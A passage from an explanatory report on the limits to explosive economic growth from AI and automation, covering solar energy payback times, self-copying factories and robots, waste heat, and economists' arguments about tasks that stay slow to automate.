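| Power stations in today's American mix | about one month |

The European solar figures come from *Environmental life cycle assessment of electricity from PV systems* (Frischknecht, 2022), which compares four types of panel. *Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) also gives an energy payback time of about one year, depending on location. The Indian and Canadian figures come from *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (pv magazine, 2021). India's payback time is shorter than Canada's partly because India has more sun and partly because of how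 analysts count the energy saved. They usually credit a panel with the fuel that the local grid would have burned to produce the same electricity, so payback times are shorter where power stations are inefficient.

This convention can make solar power look better than it would in an economy without fossil fuels. Philipps and Warmuth (2025) count each unit of solar electricity as 2.9 units of fuel when they compare payback times from different years. If a solar panel factory replaced the fuel it burned for heat with the same amount of electricity, its panels would take up to 2.9 times as long to repay that energy.

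The nuclear estimates differ mainly in the energy they assume for uranium enrichment, which used far more electricity in older plants. Manfred Lenzen's 2008 review, which counted fuel, waste and demolition as well as construction, put the energy payback time at about 6.5 years for the most common reactors. A 2013 study by Daniel Weißbach and colleagues implies less than a year. Growth depends mainly on the energy needed before a reactor starts, because a running reactor can supply the energy to make its later fuel.

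The last two rows are Binder's calculations from American input-output tables. Each covers only the industry's own product, so the power station figure leaves out the gas and coal the stations burn. Fossil fuel equipment pays for itself quickly because natural processes have already collected and stored the energy.

For an economy that runs on electricity from solar farms, the same method gives a payback time of about 1.6 years, longer than for any other industry. This alone limits growth to 0.64 per year, and the rest of the economy's capital needs lower the maximum to 0.48. With today's energy sources, the maximum is 1.15. Free energy would raise it only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

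Solar payback times are still falling. Philipps and Warmuth found that over 24 years they fell by 12.8% with each doubling of cumulative production. If that continued for eight more doublings, a payback time of one year would fall to about four months.

### A solar system that repays its energy in days

In the fourth part of his series, Binder asks how short the payback time could become if engineers designed the whole system for rapid growth. He assumes the system uses much less material, but leaves the energy needed per kilogram roughly as it is today. That energy has limited room to fall, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice the thermodynamic minimum.

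Philipps and Warmuth put the weight of a conventional panel at 11.6 kilograms per square metre, about two thirds of it glass. Binder's panel is a plastic film that weighs 0.1 kilograms per square metre. Machines would unroll it across the ground and fasten it with steel staples. The panel would have two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light well, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. It would last one year instead of 25, which would be long enough in an economy that doubled every few weeks.

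Building a solar power system with a 1,000-kilometre power line and batteries for the night takes 0.90 megajoules of energy for each watt it delivers, and the panels account for a small part of that.

| Part | Energy to build (megajoules per watt) |
|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 |
| Cables, converters and power line | 0.57 |
| Iron-air batteries | 0.17 |
| Total | 0.90 |

One watt delivers 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the payback time is 0.90/0.0864, or about 10.4 days. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They waste nearly half the energy, but they take far less energy to make than lithium batteries.

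The factories that make all this take energy to build too. In a fast-growing economy most of them are new, so they have had little time to spread that energy over their output. At a growth rate of g per day, a factory is on average 1/g days old, and Binder finds that factories lengthen the payback time to

T = 10.4 + 154g days

The number 154 is a sum over 36 processes, such as smelting aluminium and making the steel towers. Growth is at most 1/T, so the maximum rate g satisfies 154g² + 10.4g = 1. This gives g = 0.054 per day, or a doubling in 13 days. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build factories lengthens the doubling time to 16 days.

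Binder's other designs, with shorter power lines or no batteries, have doubling times between 9 and 23 days. With delays of up to 12 days at each link in the supply chain, the range is about ten days to a month. If the factories needed as much capital as today's, the 1,000-kilometre system would still double in about 32 days, not counting delays.

Nobody has built such a system, and several parts are unproven. Two-layer perovskite cells have converted 28% of sunlight in the laboratory, but Binder assumes that mass-produced film will convert 25% and survive a year outdoors. Chemists have tested the catalyst in his batteries for only a few hundred hours. He used Claude to help design the system, to work out how light each factory could be, and to estimate that most factories would take two to three weeks to build. That estimate includes producing each factory's materials and starting it up,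 which now takes companies months or years.

Binder's delivery vehicles also need about one nineteenth as much capital as today's trucking industry per unit of energy that passes through them, partly because they run around the clock. The calculation using today's factories shows that the result does not depend heavily on such savings. But that calculation still assumes the untested panels and batteries, which save much more.

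Materials would limit how large this system could become. At 100 terawatts, only about two and a half doublings from today's energy use, it would need more iodine and caesium than known reserves contain. Producers could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks engineers could design panels without caesium. Copper reserves would be enough for about 1,100 terawatts.

Even if all of this worked, it would show only that energy need not prevent doublings within a month. Binder accepts that robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could hold growth well below that rate.

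### Waste heat

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth has to radiate into space. In 2011 the physicist Tom Murphy calculated that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water in about 400 years, whatever the source of the energy.

A hot surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero. The Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts of sunlight and has an average surface temperature of 288 kelvin. If people release W terawatts of extra heat and nothing else changes, the temperature becomes

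288 × (1 + W/122,000)^(1/4)

Heating Earth's surface to 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, would take about 221,000 terawatts of extra heat. Energy use would reach that level after between 13 and 14 doublings from today, or in about 14 years if it doubled every year.

Heat would become a problem much sooner. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 2,000 terawatts of heat over the whole planet, and climate scientists expect this to cause about 3°C of warming. Nuclear power stations would release that much heat after fewer than seven doublings of today's energy use. At that point they would supply only about 670 terawatts of electricity, because they convert only about a third of their heat.

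Solar panels add less heat than this because the ground would have absorbed much of the sunlight anyway. But a bright desert reflects about a third of the sunlight, while a dark panel reflects less than a tenth. At a desert site that receives 200 watts per square metre, each square metre of panel adds nearly 50 watts of heat, slightly more than the 40 watts of electricity it delivers. Panels floating on the sea would add almost no heat, since water already absorbs more than 90% of sunlight.

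## Estimates for machines that copy themselves

Binder's growth rates come from statistics on whole industries. Other researchers have started with a single machine or factory and estimated how long it would take to copy itself. Their estimates range from about five weeks to a few years, and all depend on how much the machine can get from outside.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its parts and inputs that a self-copying system makes itself. Engineers can measure it by weight, by number of parts or by cost. The choice matters because a robot's computer chips weigh very little but are among the hardest parts to make.

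Suppose a 100-tonne factory can build another 100 tonnes of the same equipment in a year, but has to buy 5% of the weight from outside suppliers. Its closure is 95%. The most that the factory and its copies can add in a year is

largest yearly addition = outside supply / (1 − closure)

If suppliers can deliver 1,000 tonnes of these parts a year, the limit is 1,000/0.05, or 20,000 tonnes of new factories a year. Doubling every year, the factories would reach 20,000 tonnes in less than eight years. They could double once more the following year, but then they would grow by 50%, 33% and 25% in the next three years. If the suppliers expanded by 3% a year, the factories' growth would eventually settle at 3% too.

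Raising closure to 99% would lift the limit fivefold, but factories that double every year would reach the new limit only 2.3 years later. To keep doubling every year, they would have to make everything themselves or find substitutes for the parts they can't make. The world economy has a similar problem today, since it makes all its own machines but cannot manufacture workers.

Adding a machine to make a missing part can create a need for other missing parts, because the new machine has parts of its own. NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) explains that the list of parts stops growing only if each kind of part requires, on average, less than one new kind. If each requires an average of 0.9, a design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends with 1,000/(1 − 0.9), or 10,000. The list must be finite for industry as a whole, since people and existing machines together make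 every machine now in use. Nobody knows how small a self-sufficient set of machines could be.

### Machine shops and printers

A machine can copy itself easily if the parts it is given are complicated enough. NASA gives the example of a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse in an otherwise finished robot. In 2003 the engineer Jackrit Suthakorn and colleagues built a robot that could assemble a copy of itself in 135 seconds from modules that people had made.

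A machine shop can copy much more of itself. Given steel, a skilled machinist and enough time, it can make nearly all its own parts except the electronics. In *It's time for a self-reproducing machine* (2024), the engineer Carl Feynman estimates that one machinist would need about a year to make a whole shop. He took the price of the machines, subtracted the cost of the steel and treated the rest as wages. This overstates the labour, because the price also covers transport, marketing and profit. One professional machinist he asked gave a similar estimate.

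Feynman then imagines a shop one fifth as long, wide and high, which would weigh 50 kilograms instead of 6,250. A cutting tool that moves at the usual speed crosses a part in a fifth of the time if the part is a fifth as long. Robot arms could work four times as many hours as a machinist, but Feynman assumes they would take twice as long over each task. The copying time is then

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years

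or about five weeks. Nobody has built such a machine, mainly because no AI system can yet do everything that a machinist does. One commenter on the proposal had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying to automate its production fully. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but they still needed people.

The materials for Feynman's machine are, by weight, 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including all the electronics. In his plan, one machine becomes a billion within three years. Each copy would need about a kilogram of parts that the machines could not make, so the last doubling would use half a billion sets of these parts in five weeks. The world makes about 1.2 billion smartphones a year, or roughly 120 million in five weeks. Unless electronics factories expanded enormously, they would limit growth well before the billionth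 machine.

The best-known real attempt is RepRap, a 3D printer that prints plastic parts for other printers. *Towards a self-manufacturing rapid prototyping machine* reports that the first version made 48% of its own parts, not counting fasteners. The paper describes 67% as achievable soon, and 94% if the printer could also print resin, a conductive alloy and a flexible polymer. The RepRap website now gives a figure of about 70%. These percentages count parts, so a plastic bracket counts as much as a motor, and the printers still cannot make their own chips.

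People also have to assemble the printers. Jones, Haufe and colleagues (2011), in *RepRap*, explain that this was deliberate and compare the relationship to that of flowers and bees, with people assembling the printers in return for useful objects. They estimate that about 4,500 machines existed after two and a half years, which is a doubling every two and a half months if the count started from one. Low closure did not slow this growth, because hobbyists could buy motors and chips cheaply from a much larger industry. But Hackaday's *Machines That Build Other Machines* (2016) points out that after ten years no printer could truly build itself, and that buying a printer was usually cheaper than making one.

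Robots have also helped make robots for more than four decades. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe a plant that the Japanese company Fanuc planned to open in 1980, where robots would make other robots under the supervision of 100 people. Fanuc expected output to rise from $70 million in the first year to $300 million after five years, with only 200 people. The robot industry has nevertheless grown at an ordinary pace since then. Its factories buy most of their materials and components from other companies, and customers have needed only a limited number of robots.

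### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed design for a self-copying factory came from a NASA summer study in 1980. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) traces the idea's appeal to an earlier group's estimates for making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, starting with 100 tons of machinery. An ordinary factory of that size would take 6,000 years, while one that first copied itself would take less than 20.

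In the study's design, a 100-tonne "seed" lands on the Moon and takes a year to unpack. Robots melt the soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig up more soil as raw material. One part of the factory extracts chemical elements from the soil, another makes parts, and a third assembles them. The listed equipment totals between 63 and 146 tonnes, which gives some idea of how uncertain the design was.

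After unpacking, the factory produces 100 tonnes of its own equipment in each working year. If every factory builds its own copy, the number of factories doubles each working year and reaches 512 in the tenth. If all the factories work together on each new one, it starts contributing as soon as it is finished, so the first copy takes a year, the next half a year and the one after that a third of a year. Growth then approaches a continuous rate of 1.0 per working year, and the number of factories reaches 12,367 in the tenth year.

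NASA's table counts each working year as two calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory gets no sunlight for half of each lunar month. In calendar time, the faster rate is therefore about 0.5 per year, or a doubling every 17 months. This is close to Binder's 0.59 but adds little support for it, because the lunar team assumed that the factory would produce 100 tonnes a year.

The team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain the elements it needed. They compared a factory made from 18 elements with two mixtures based on American consumption of materials.

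| Basis for the factory's materials | Elements | Soil needed for complete closure (kg per kg of product) |
|---|---|---|
| The team's lunar design | 18 | 45 |
| Simplified American consumption | 28 | 1,631 |
| Detailed American consumption | 84 | 2,984 |

In all three cases, between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil would provide more than 90% of the materials. The last few per cent are so hard to obtain because they include elements that are rare on the Moon. The team concluded that complete closure was possible in principle, but that importing 5% to 10% from Earth might be cheaper at first. Earlier studies of lunar factories that did not copy themselves had assumed closure of 90% to 96%. The main imports, called "vitamin parts", were microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

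Imports from Earth would soon become a burden. At 95% closure, each copy needs 5 imported tonnes, so doubling 512 factories would take 2,560 tonnes.

NASA's head, Robert Frosch, said in 1979 that the technology for self-copying machines already existed and that engineers could develop them in about a decade. According to Freitas and Merkle, the agency's next leaders chose not to fund the work. Nobody has since built a machine that makes all its own parts from raw materials.

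Later researchers have kept the idea but changed the starting point. *Are self-replicating machines feasible?*, by the engineer Alex Ellery, considers near-complete closure the most critical problem. *Self-Replication Technology for Ubiquitous Space Exploration* (2024) proposes landing only 10 tonnes of equipment, which would grow to 100 tonnes before making its first copy. A 2013 plan by the physicist Philip Metzger and colleagues, described in Fabbaloo's *3D Printing the Key to the Solar System* (2016), starts with simple machines that cannot copy themselves. Each generation builds a more capable one until the whole system can supply itself. Metzger's team estimated that this would take about 20 years and as little as 12 tonnes of cargo. The plan postpones the hardest design problem, since the system must still eventually reach complete closure.

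### From the six-year doubling to one year

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, considers robots on Earth, where existing industry can supply whatever they cannot yet make. It divides growth into three stages. First, AI makes human workers more productive by directing them. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots in automated factories. Finally, very small machines build things at the scale of atoms.

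Davidson and Hadshar estimate that having AI direct human workers could raise physical output about tenfold without better robots. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and twice as many people might do manual work as AI took over office jobs. The threefold gain for firms looks high compared with the 50% gap between top and average plants in the American statistics that Binder uses. The tenfold gain would happen only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

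Continued growth would depend on how fast robots could multiply. The number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, but that pace reflects demand for machines that can do only a few jobs. Davidson and Hadshar therefore estimate the doubling time for fully capable robots in two ways.

One estimate compares the value factories add with the value of their physical capital. American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all their output were new capital of the same kind, they would double their capital in about two years. Better management by AI might make factories two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less. But the calculation leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, which usually need more capital per dollar of value added. Binder's input-output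 calculation includes them.

The other method asks how long a humanoid robot would take to earn its own cost. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours, and twice as productively, would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to between one and two years, because the robots would have to build new factories and building them quickly costs more. They then shorten it to about a year, because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose salaries are part of a robot's cost. A further weakness of this method is that it values the robot's work at today's wages, which would fall once robots became common.

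Davidson and Hadshar conclude in the main text that the first doublings would take on the order of a year, but the appendix with their calculations ends with an estimate of "a few years". They call their work a rough research note and say they have less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. They also credit Binder with helping to suggest the factory method, which is another reason not to treat their work and his as independent.

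### How many humanoid robots could companies make?

Before robots can multiply by themselves, people have to build the first ones. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months. Denain and Rivière doubt this pace is a reliable guide, because most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity. Manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms, which do useful work in many factories, and that output takes about eight years to double.

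The scarcest components are reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The humanoid in Denain and Rivière's parts list needs six reducers of one type and four of another. The world makes about 3 million of the first type a year and about 2 million of the second, so either type would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry bought any. If reducers were plentiful, torque sensors would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors would limit it to about 4.5 million.

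Manufacturers can expand the supply of all these parts. Denain and Rivière suppose that humanoid robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, and estimate how many would be produced per year three years after that.

| Humanoids per year at the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5 to 10 million | plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively |
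| More than 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

Companies would spend much of 2028 building factories, which takes six to nine months in China at best and usually more than two years elsewhere. Even 10 million robots a year, each doing the work of four people, would replace only about 1% of the world's workers annually. The estimates deliberately leave out robots that help build robots, so they describe only the start of such growth.

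Benjamin Todd gives a far higher estimate in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (January 2025), suggesting that converted car factories might be making a billion robots a year in perhaps less than five years. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing 135 million tonnes in total. If factories switched half that capacity, by weight, to 80-kilogram robots, they could make more than 800 million a year.

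Counting by weight ignores how hard the parts are to make. A humanoid that costs $100,000 and weighs 80 kilograms costs $1,250 per kilogram, while a $30,000 car costs about $20. Car factories make far fewer precision reducers than a billion robots would need. Todd acknowledges that a missing component could hold production back. He calculates that without converted car factories, doubling every year from 10,000 robots would take 17 years to reach a billion, though he guesses that advanced AI could make expansion two to ten times faster than in the past. In a discussion of *How quickly could robots scale up?*, a commenter guesses that superintelligent AI would reach a billion robots a year within about a year, but admits to hand-waving.

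Robots would also have to become much more reliable. IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* reports that many industrial customers expect machines to work 99.99% of the time, which humanoids have so far managed only in specific tasks. A production line that needed 100 robots at once would run only 37% of the time if each robot worked 99% of the time and failed independently. At 99.99% each, the line would run 99% of the time.

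### Learning curves

Manufacturers usually learn to make a product more cheaply as they make more of it. A learning curve describes this with the equation

cost = cost of the first unit × (total number made so far)^(−b)

where b measures how fast costs fall. Each doubling of total production then cuts the cost by the same percentage. Todd assumes 20%, roughly the figure for solar panels. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, would lower the cost of a humanoid from $100,000 to about $10,000.

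Lower costs would also mean faster growth for self-copying machines. If a robot takes half as much machinery and robot labour to make, the same robots and factories can make twice as many each year. *The Industrial Explosion* lists how many doublings of production it took to halve costs in related industries.

| Industry | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
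| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 |
| Robots | 1 |

The robot figure comes from ARK Invest, an investment company that has not published the data behind it. Davidson and Hadshar also give values of 3 for the whole economy, 2 to 10 for farming and 0.2 for computer chips. These three estimates come from a study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that measured research effort instead of production, so they apply only if research expands as fast as the robot stock. From this evidence, Davidson and Hadshar judge that the robot stock would probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

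The difference between one and five is large. The next table assumes that the first doubling takes a year and that growth then speeds up by the same factor after every doubling.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Fourth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 5 | 8 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 6.5 weeks | 4.4 years |
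| 1 | 6.5 weeks | 17 hours | 2.0 years |

This pattern matches Roodman's equation for world output, with B equal to one divided by the number in the first column. Output therefore also reaches infinity within a few years if nothing interferes. Growth would have to slow before then, because a factory that takes months to build cannot double its output in 17 hours.

Davidson and Hadshar run into the same problem when they extend the curves to the largest number of robots that sunlight could power. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoids, about a billion times as many as companies have made so far. By then the doubling time would be a few days if costs fall slowly, a few hours in the middle case, and less than a second if they fall fast.

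The early doublings are more believable, because they stay within the range that real industries have covered. Even so, better robots alone would not be enough. If robots became ten times cheaper but steelworks and power stations did not, those plants would soon limit growth. Davidson and Hadshar accept that any type of equipment that improved slowly and had no substitute could hold back the rest. Industries' costs also fell in the past partly because other industries supplied cheaper materials and better tools. An economy in which everything doubles at once would have no outside industries to supply them.

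### The comparison with living things

Because the learning curves give impossible answers in the long run, Davidson and Hadshar turn to biology to estimate the fastest possible growth. Some single-celled algae double in a few hours. Fruit fly populations can double within days in ideal conditions, and rat populations in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar prefer the animals as a guide because they have brains and can behave in complicated ways. They conclude that the number of robots might eventually double in days or weeks.

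Small things copy themselves faster partly because of geometry. An organism takes in food through its surface, and one that is half as long has a quarter of the surface but an eighth of the mass, so it has twice as much surface per gram and can take in its own weight in half the time. Moving parts also have less distance to cover in a small machine, which is why Feynman's small machine shop would be faster than a full-sized one.

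The rule does not hold at every size. Under the rule, a machine shop shrunk to a millionth of its length, about that of a large bacterium, would copy itself in about 30 seconds instead of a year. The fastest known bacterium takes almost ten minutes, so other steps, such as making proteins, must limit its speed.

Some industrial processes work less well at small scale. Molten steel, for example, loses heat through its surface, so a small batch cools faster than a large one. Feynman guesses that a steel mill would have to melt at least a cubic metre at a time, enough for about 100 of his machines. A mill of that size could keep 15,000 of them supplied, so the smallest complete system would be much larger than a single machine.

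Organisms also cannot make most of what industry needs. They work at mild temperatures, mainly with water, carbon and a few other elements. They can make wood, shell and silk, but not steel beams, copper cables, turbines or computer chips. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that fast-copying machines could eventually stop copying themselves and build larger machines on instructions from AI, but they concede that fruit flies may not be able to follow arbitrary instructions.

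Flies also have low closure. They live on fruit and yeast, so their numbers can double every few days only while the food lasts. Jones and colleagues point out that nearly all organisms depend on other species in some way. Algae are a better comparison, because they can grow from carbon dioxide, water, minerals and sunlight. But they too slow down in a crowded pond, where the cells at the top shade those below.

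Living things show that physics allows complicated systems, some with brains, to copy themselves within days. Estimating how fast industry could copy itself would require a design that lists every part and a measured time for making each one. Binder's minimal solar system comes closest, but it has not been built, and the design leaves out the robots and chips that would run it.

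## Tasks that stay slow: why many economists expect much less

The fastest growth estimates, both for whole industries and for self-copying robots, assume that machines can do every job in production. Many economists expect machines to take over most jobs but not all, and even a few remaining jobs can reduce a lasting boom to a one-time gain.

### If 5% of the work still needs people

Suppose machines can do 95% of the work in an economy, and people have to do the rest. Let K be the amount of automated work and L the amount of human work. Both start at 1, and

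output = 1 / (0.95/K + 0.05/L)

The table shows what happens as K grows while L stays at 1.

| Automated work (K) | Output | Share of income paid for human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 98% |
| Unlimited | 20 | 100% |

Output can rise at most twentyfold, however many machines the economy builds. If it rose that much in ten years, growth would average about 35% a year, fast enough to count as explosive. After that, output could grow only if people did more of the remaining work or got better at it.

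The last column illustrates Baumol's cost disease, which William Baumol and William Bowen described in the 1960s using the performing arts. A string quartet needs as many musicians and minutes to play a Beethoven piece as it did in 1800, while a factory worker now produces many times more. Concert halls have to pay musicians enough to keep them from taking other jobs, so concerts become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Spending shifts towards activities that improve slowly, and their slow growth then counts for more in total growth. In the table, 1% more automated work adds about 0.7% to output when K is 10, but less than 0.2% when K is 100.

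This has already happened in farming. Benjamin Jones, an economist who reviewed Davidson's report on explosive growth, mentions an Illinois farmer who harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours in 2018 with a single combine. Food became so cheap that farming fell from about half of American GDP to a couple of per cent, so further progress in farming now adds little to growth.

### How easily machines can make up for people

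The ceiling of 20 depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for less of another. At zero, production needs the inputs in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At one or above, enough machines could make up for any shortage of people, and there would be no ceiling. The example uses 0.5. For any elasticity σ below one, if human tasks account for a share s of costs, unlimited automation of everything else multiplies output by

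(1/s)^(σ/(1−σ))

This assumes that people stay in their current tasks, but workers whose jobs disappear could move to the tasks that remain. If people start out spread evenly over all tasks and then all move into the last 5%, L rises from 1 to 20 and the ceiling rises from 20 to 400. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu show in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that the exponent in the general formula becomes 1/(1−σ).

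The lower number in each cell below assumes that nobody moves, and the higher one that everybody does.

| Share of work that needs people | Elasticity 0.3 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 to 2.7 | 2 to 4 | 4 to 8 |
| 25% | 1.8 to 7.2 | 4 to 16 | 16 to 64 |
| 5% | 3.6 to 72 | 20 to 400 | 400 to 8,000 |

A decade of growth at 30% a year multiplies output by 14. Output can grow that much in five of the nine cases in the table if people can change jobs freely, but in only three if they cannot.

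Economists disagree about which column is right. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use an elasticity of 0.3, the average from a survey of earlier estimates, though they also cite recent studies that found 0.4 to 0.7. *Explosive growth from AI automation* uses a range of 0.45 to 0.87. All these estimates measure how easily capital as a whole replaces labour as a whole. Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between individual tasks must be lower, because the broader figure also reflects that firms can automate more tasks when wages rise.

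They also point to computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently. If the elasticity were above one, that share should have risen.

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, even extreme automation raises output surprisingly little. Software makes up about 2% of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that doing all of its tasks with infinite productivity would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for half of all human work, roughly the part people do at a computer, would raise output by less than a fifth. These calculations assume that the displaced programmers and clerks stay idle, so they understate the gain if those people find other work.

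### Why two centuries of automation left growth steady

In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used the same reasoning to explain how automation could continue for so long without speeding up growth. In their model, machines take over some of the remaining human tasks each year. People then concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output because those tasks were holding production back. But the same machines have to cover more tasks, which partly offsets the gain. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth can stay steady even as the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero. Growth can still become explosive in the model if machines fully automate both producing goods and finding new ideas.

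Jones and Tonetti put numbers on this process. They estimate that machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, so firms automated around 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year. The resulting concentration of workers raises the productivity of labour by

1.7% / (1 − 0.3) = 2.4% a year

By Jones and Tonetti's measure, labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, with automation accounting for all of the growth and people hardly improving at any given task. They find this believable, since a graduate today without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950.

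Jones and Tonetti estimated the share of tasks that machines do by asking ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge how far firms had automated each one in different years. In a January draft, they called this the key "weak link" in their results. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people falls from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

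### A slow explosion

Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future. In their model, part of output pays for research, research makes machines better, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run the model once with machines improving at the average rate for American business and once with machines throughout the economy improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

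At the average rate, growth per person rises from 2.0% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than with steady growth. At the computer industry's rate, growth starts at 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, and reaches 9.6% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

Growth stays slow in the model even if machines can eventually do every task. Jones and Tonetti tried three versions: machines eventually do everything, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, or 3% of tasks always need people. At the average rate of improvement, the three paths look the same for 75 years. The pace at which machines take over the remaining tasks keeps growth low, and the model bases that pace on the past.

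In the version where the human share shrinks towards zero, growth eventually approaches

long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

where Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself. Jones and Tonetti put Φ at 0.95 for average machines. With population growth of 1% a year, the economy is heading for growth of 19% a year, but very slowly. If Φ were 0.90, it would be heading for 9%, and at 1 or above growth would have no upper limit. A small error in measuring past automation could therefore change the destination completely, while making much less difference to the next few decades.

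The projections changed between drafts. The January draft put output 19% above trend by 2060 instead of 13%, and did not feature the computer scenario. By July the fastest scenario had growth of 13% in 2040, according to the blogger Bayesian Investor in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). He expects at least 30% by 2040, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner than Charles Jones is willing to consider. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement to how seriously economists take weak links.

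Charles Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He notes that computers can invert a matrix in an instant, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Epoch AI's GATE model, released in 2025, also assumes tasks are poor substitutes for one another but projects much faster growth. In GATE, the share of tasks that AI can do depends on how much computing power goes into developing it and how efficiently its software uses that power. Investors can therefore speed up automation by buying more chips, although very rapid investment costs more. Automation raises output, which pays for more chips. With the default settings, growth accelerates sharply well before AI can do every task, and the best policy would have been to invest tens of trillions of dollars in AI in 2025, many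 times what companies spent.

This large gap between recommended and actual investment could mean that investors are too cautious, or that the model makes automation too easy. GATE lets users choose how much computing full automation requires, and nobody knows the right figure. Jones and Tonetti's model could err in the opposite direction, because it ties future automation to the past pace, which would be a poor guide if one kind of machine could learn many different jobs.

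### Nordhaus's tests

If growth were about to take off, some signs might appear beforehand. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for them in American data. He defines a singularity as growth that rises without limit, and uses 20% a year as the threshold in his forecasts.

His model combines labour, which grows slowly, with what he calls information capital, which includes computers and software and improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, information capital comes to dominate production, and growth keeps rising because this capital also helps produce more of itself. In his illustration, the elasticity is 1.25 and capital becomes 10% more productive each year. Growth looks ordinary for decades, then passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of income passes 80%, and exceeds the chart's range after about 70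 years.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above one | Close to one, and the data cannot show which side | Unclear |
| Accelerating productivity | Growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Rising share of income for capital | Up almost half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive |
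| Capital growing ever faster than output | Ratio of capital to output fell slowly after 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information capital in all capital | Rising, though the share of computers and related equipment had recently fallen | Positive |
| Fast productivity growth outside the computer industry, which could reveal gains that official figures miss | No broad acceleration | Negative |

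Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive tests and found that capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years, and that information capital would take more than a century to dominate. He also checked 89 categories of consumer spending since 1929. Goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, as expected under Baumol's cost disease, but this slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

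The data in these tests end around 2015, although Nordhaus published the journal version in 2021. Newer figures allow a rough update of two of the tests. According to Jones and Tonetti's figures, capital's share of private business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120, slightly later than Nordhaus calculated. American productivity grew by 0.9% a year between 1987 and 2025, which is no sign of acceleration either.

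The tests are good evidence that computers had not started an explosion by the mid-2010s, but weaker evidence about what comes next, because a straight-line forecast assumes that machines will keep replacing people at the same rate. Nordhaus says that the elasticity need not stay constant. If machines became able to do a large class of human jobs within a few years, capital's share could jump with little sign of it in the earlier trend.

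### Acemoglu's estimate

In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu made the best-known low estimate of how much AI would raise productivity over a decade. He multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each.

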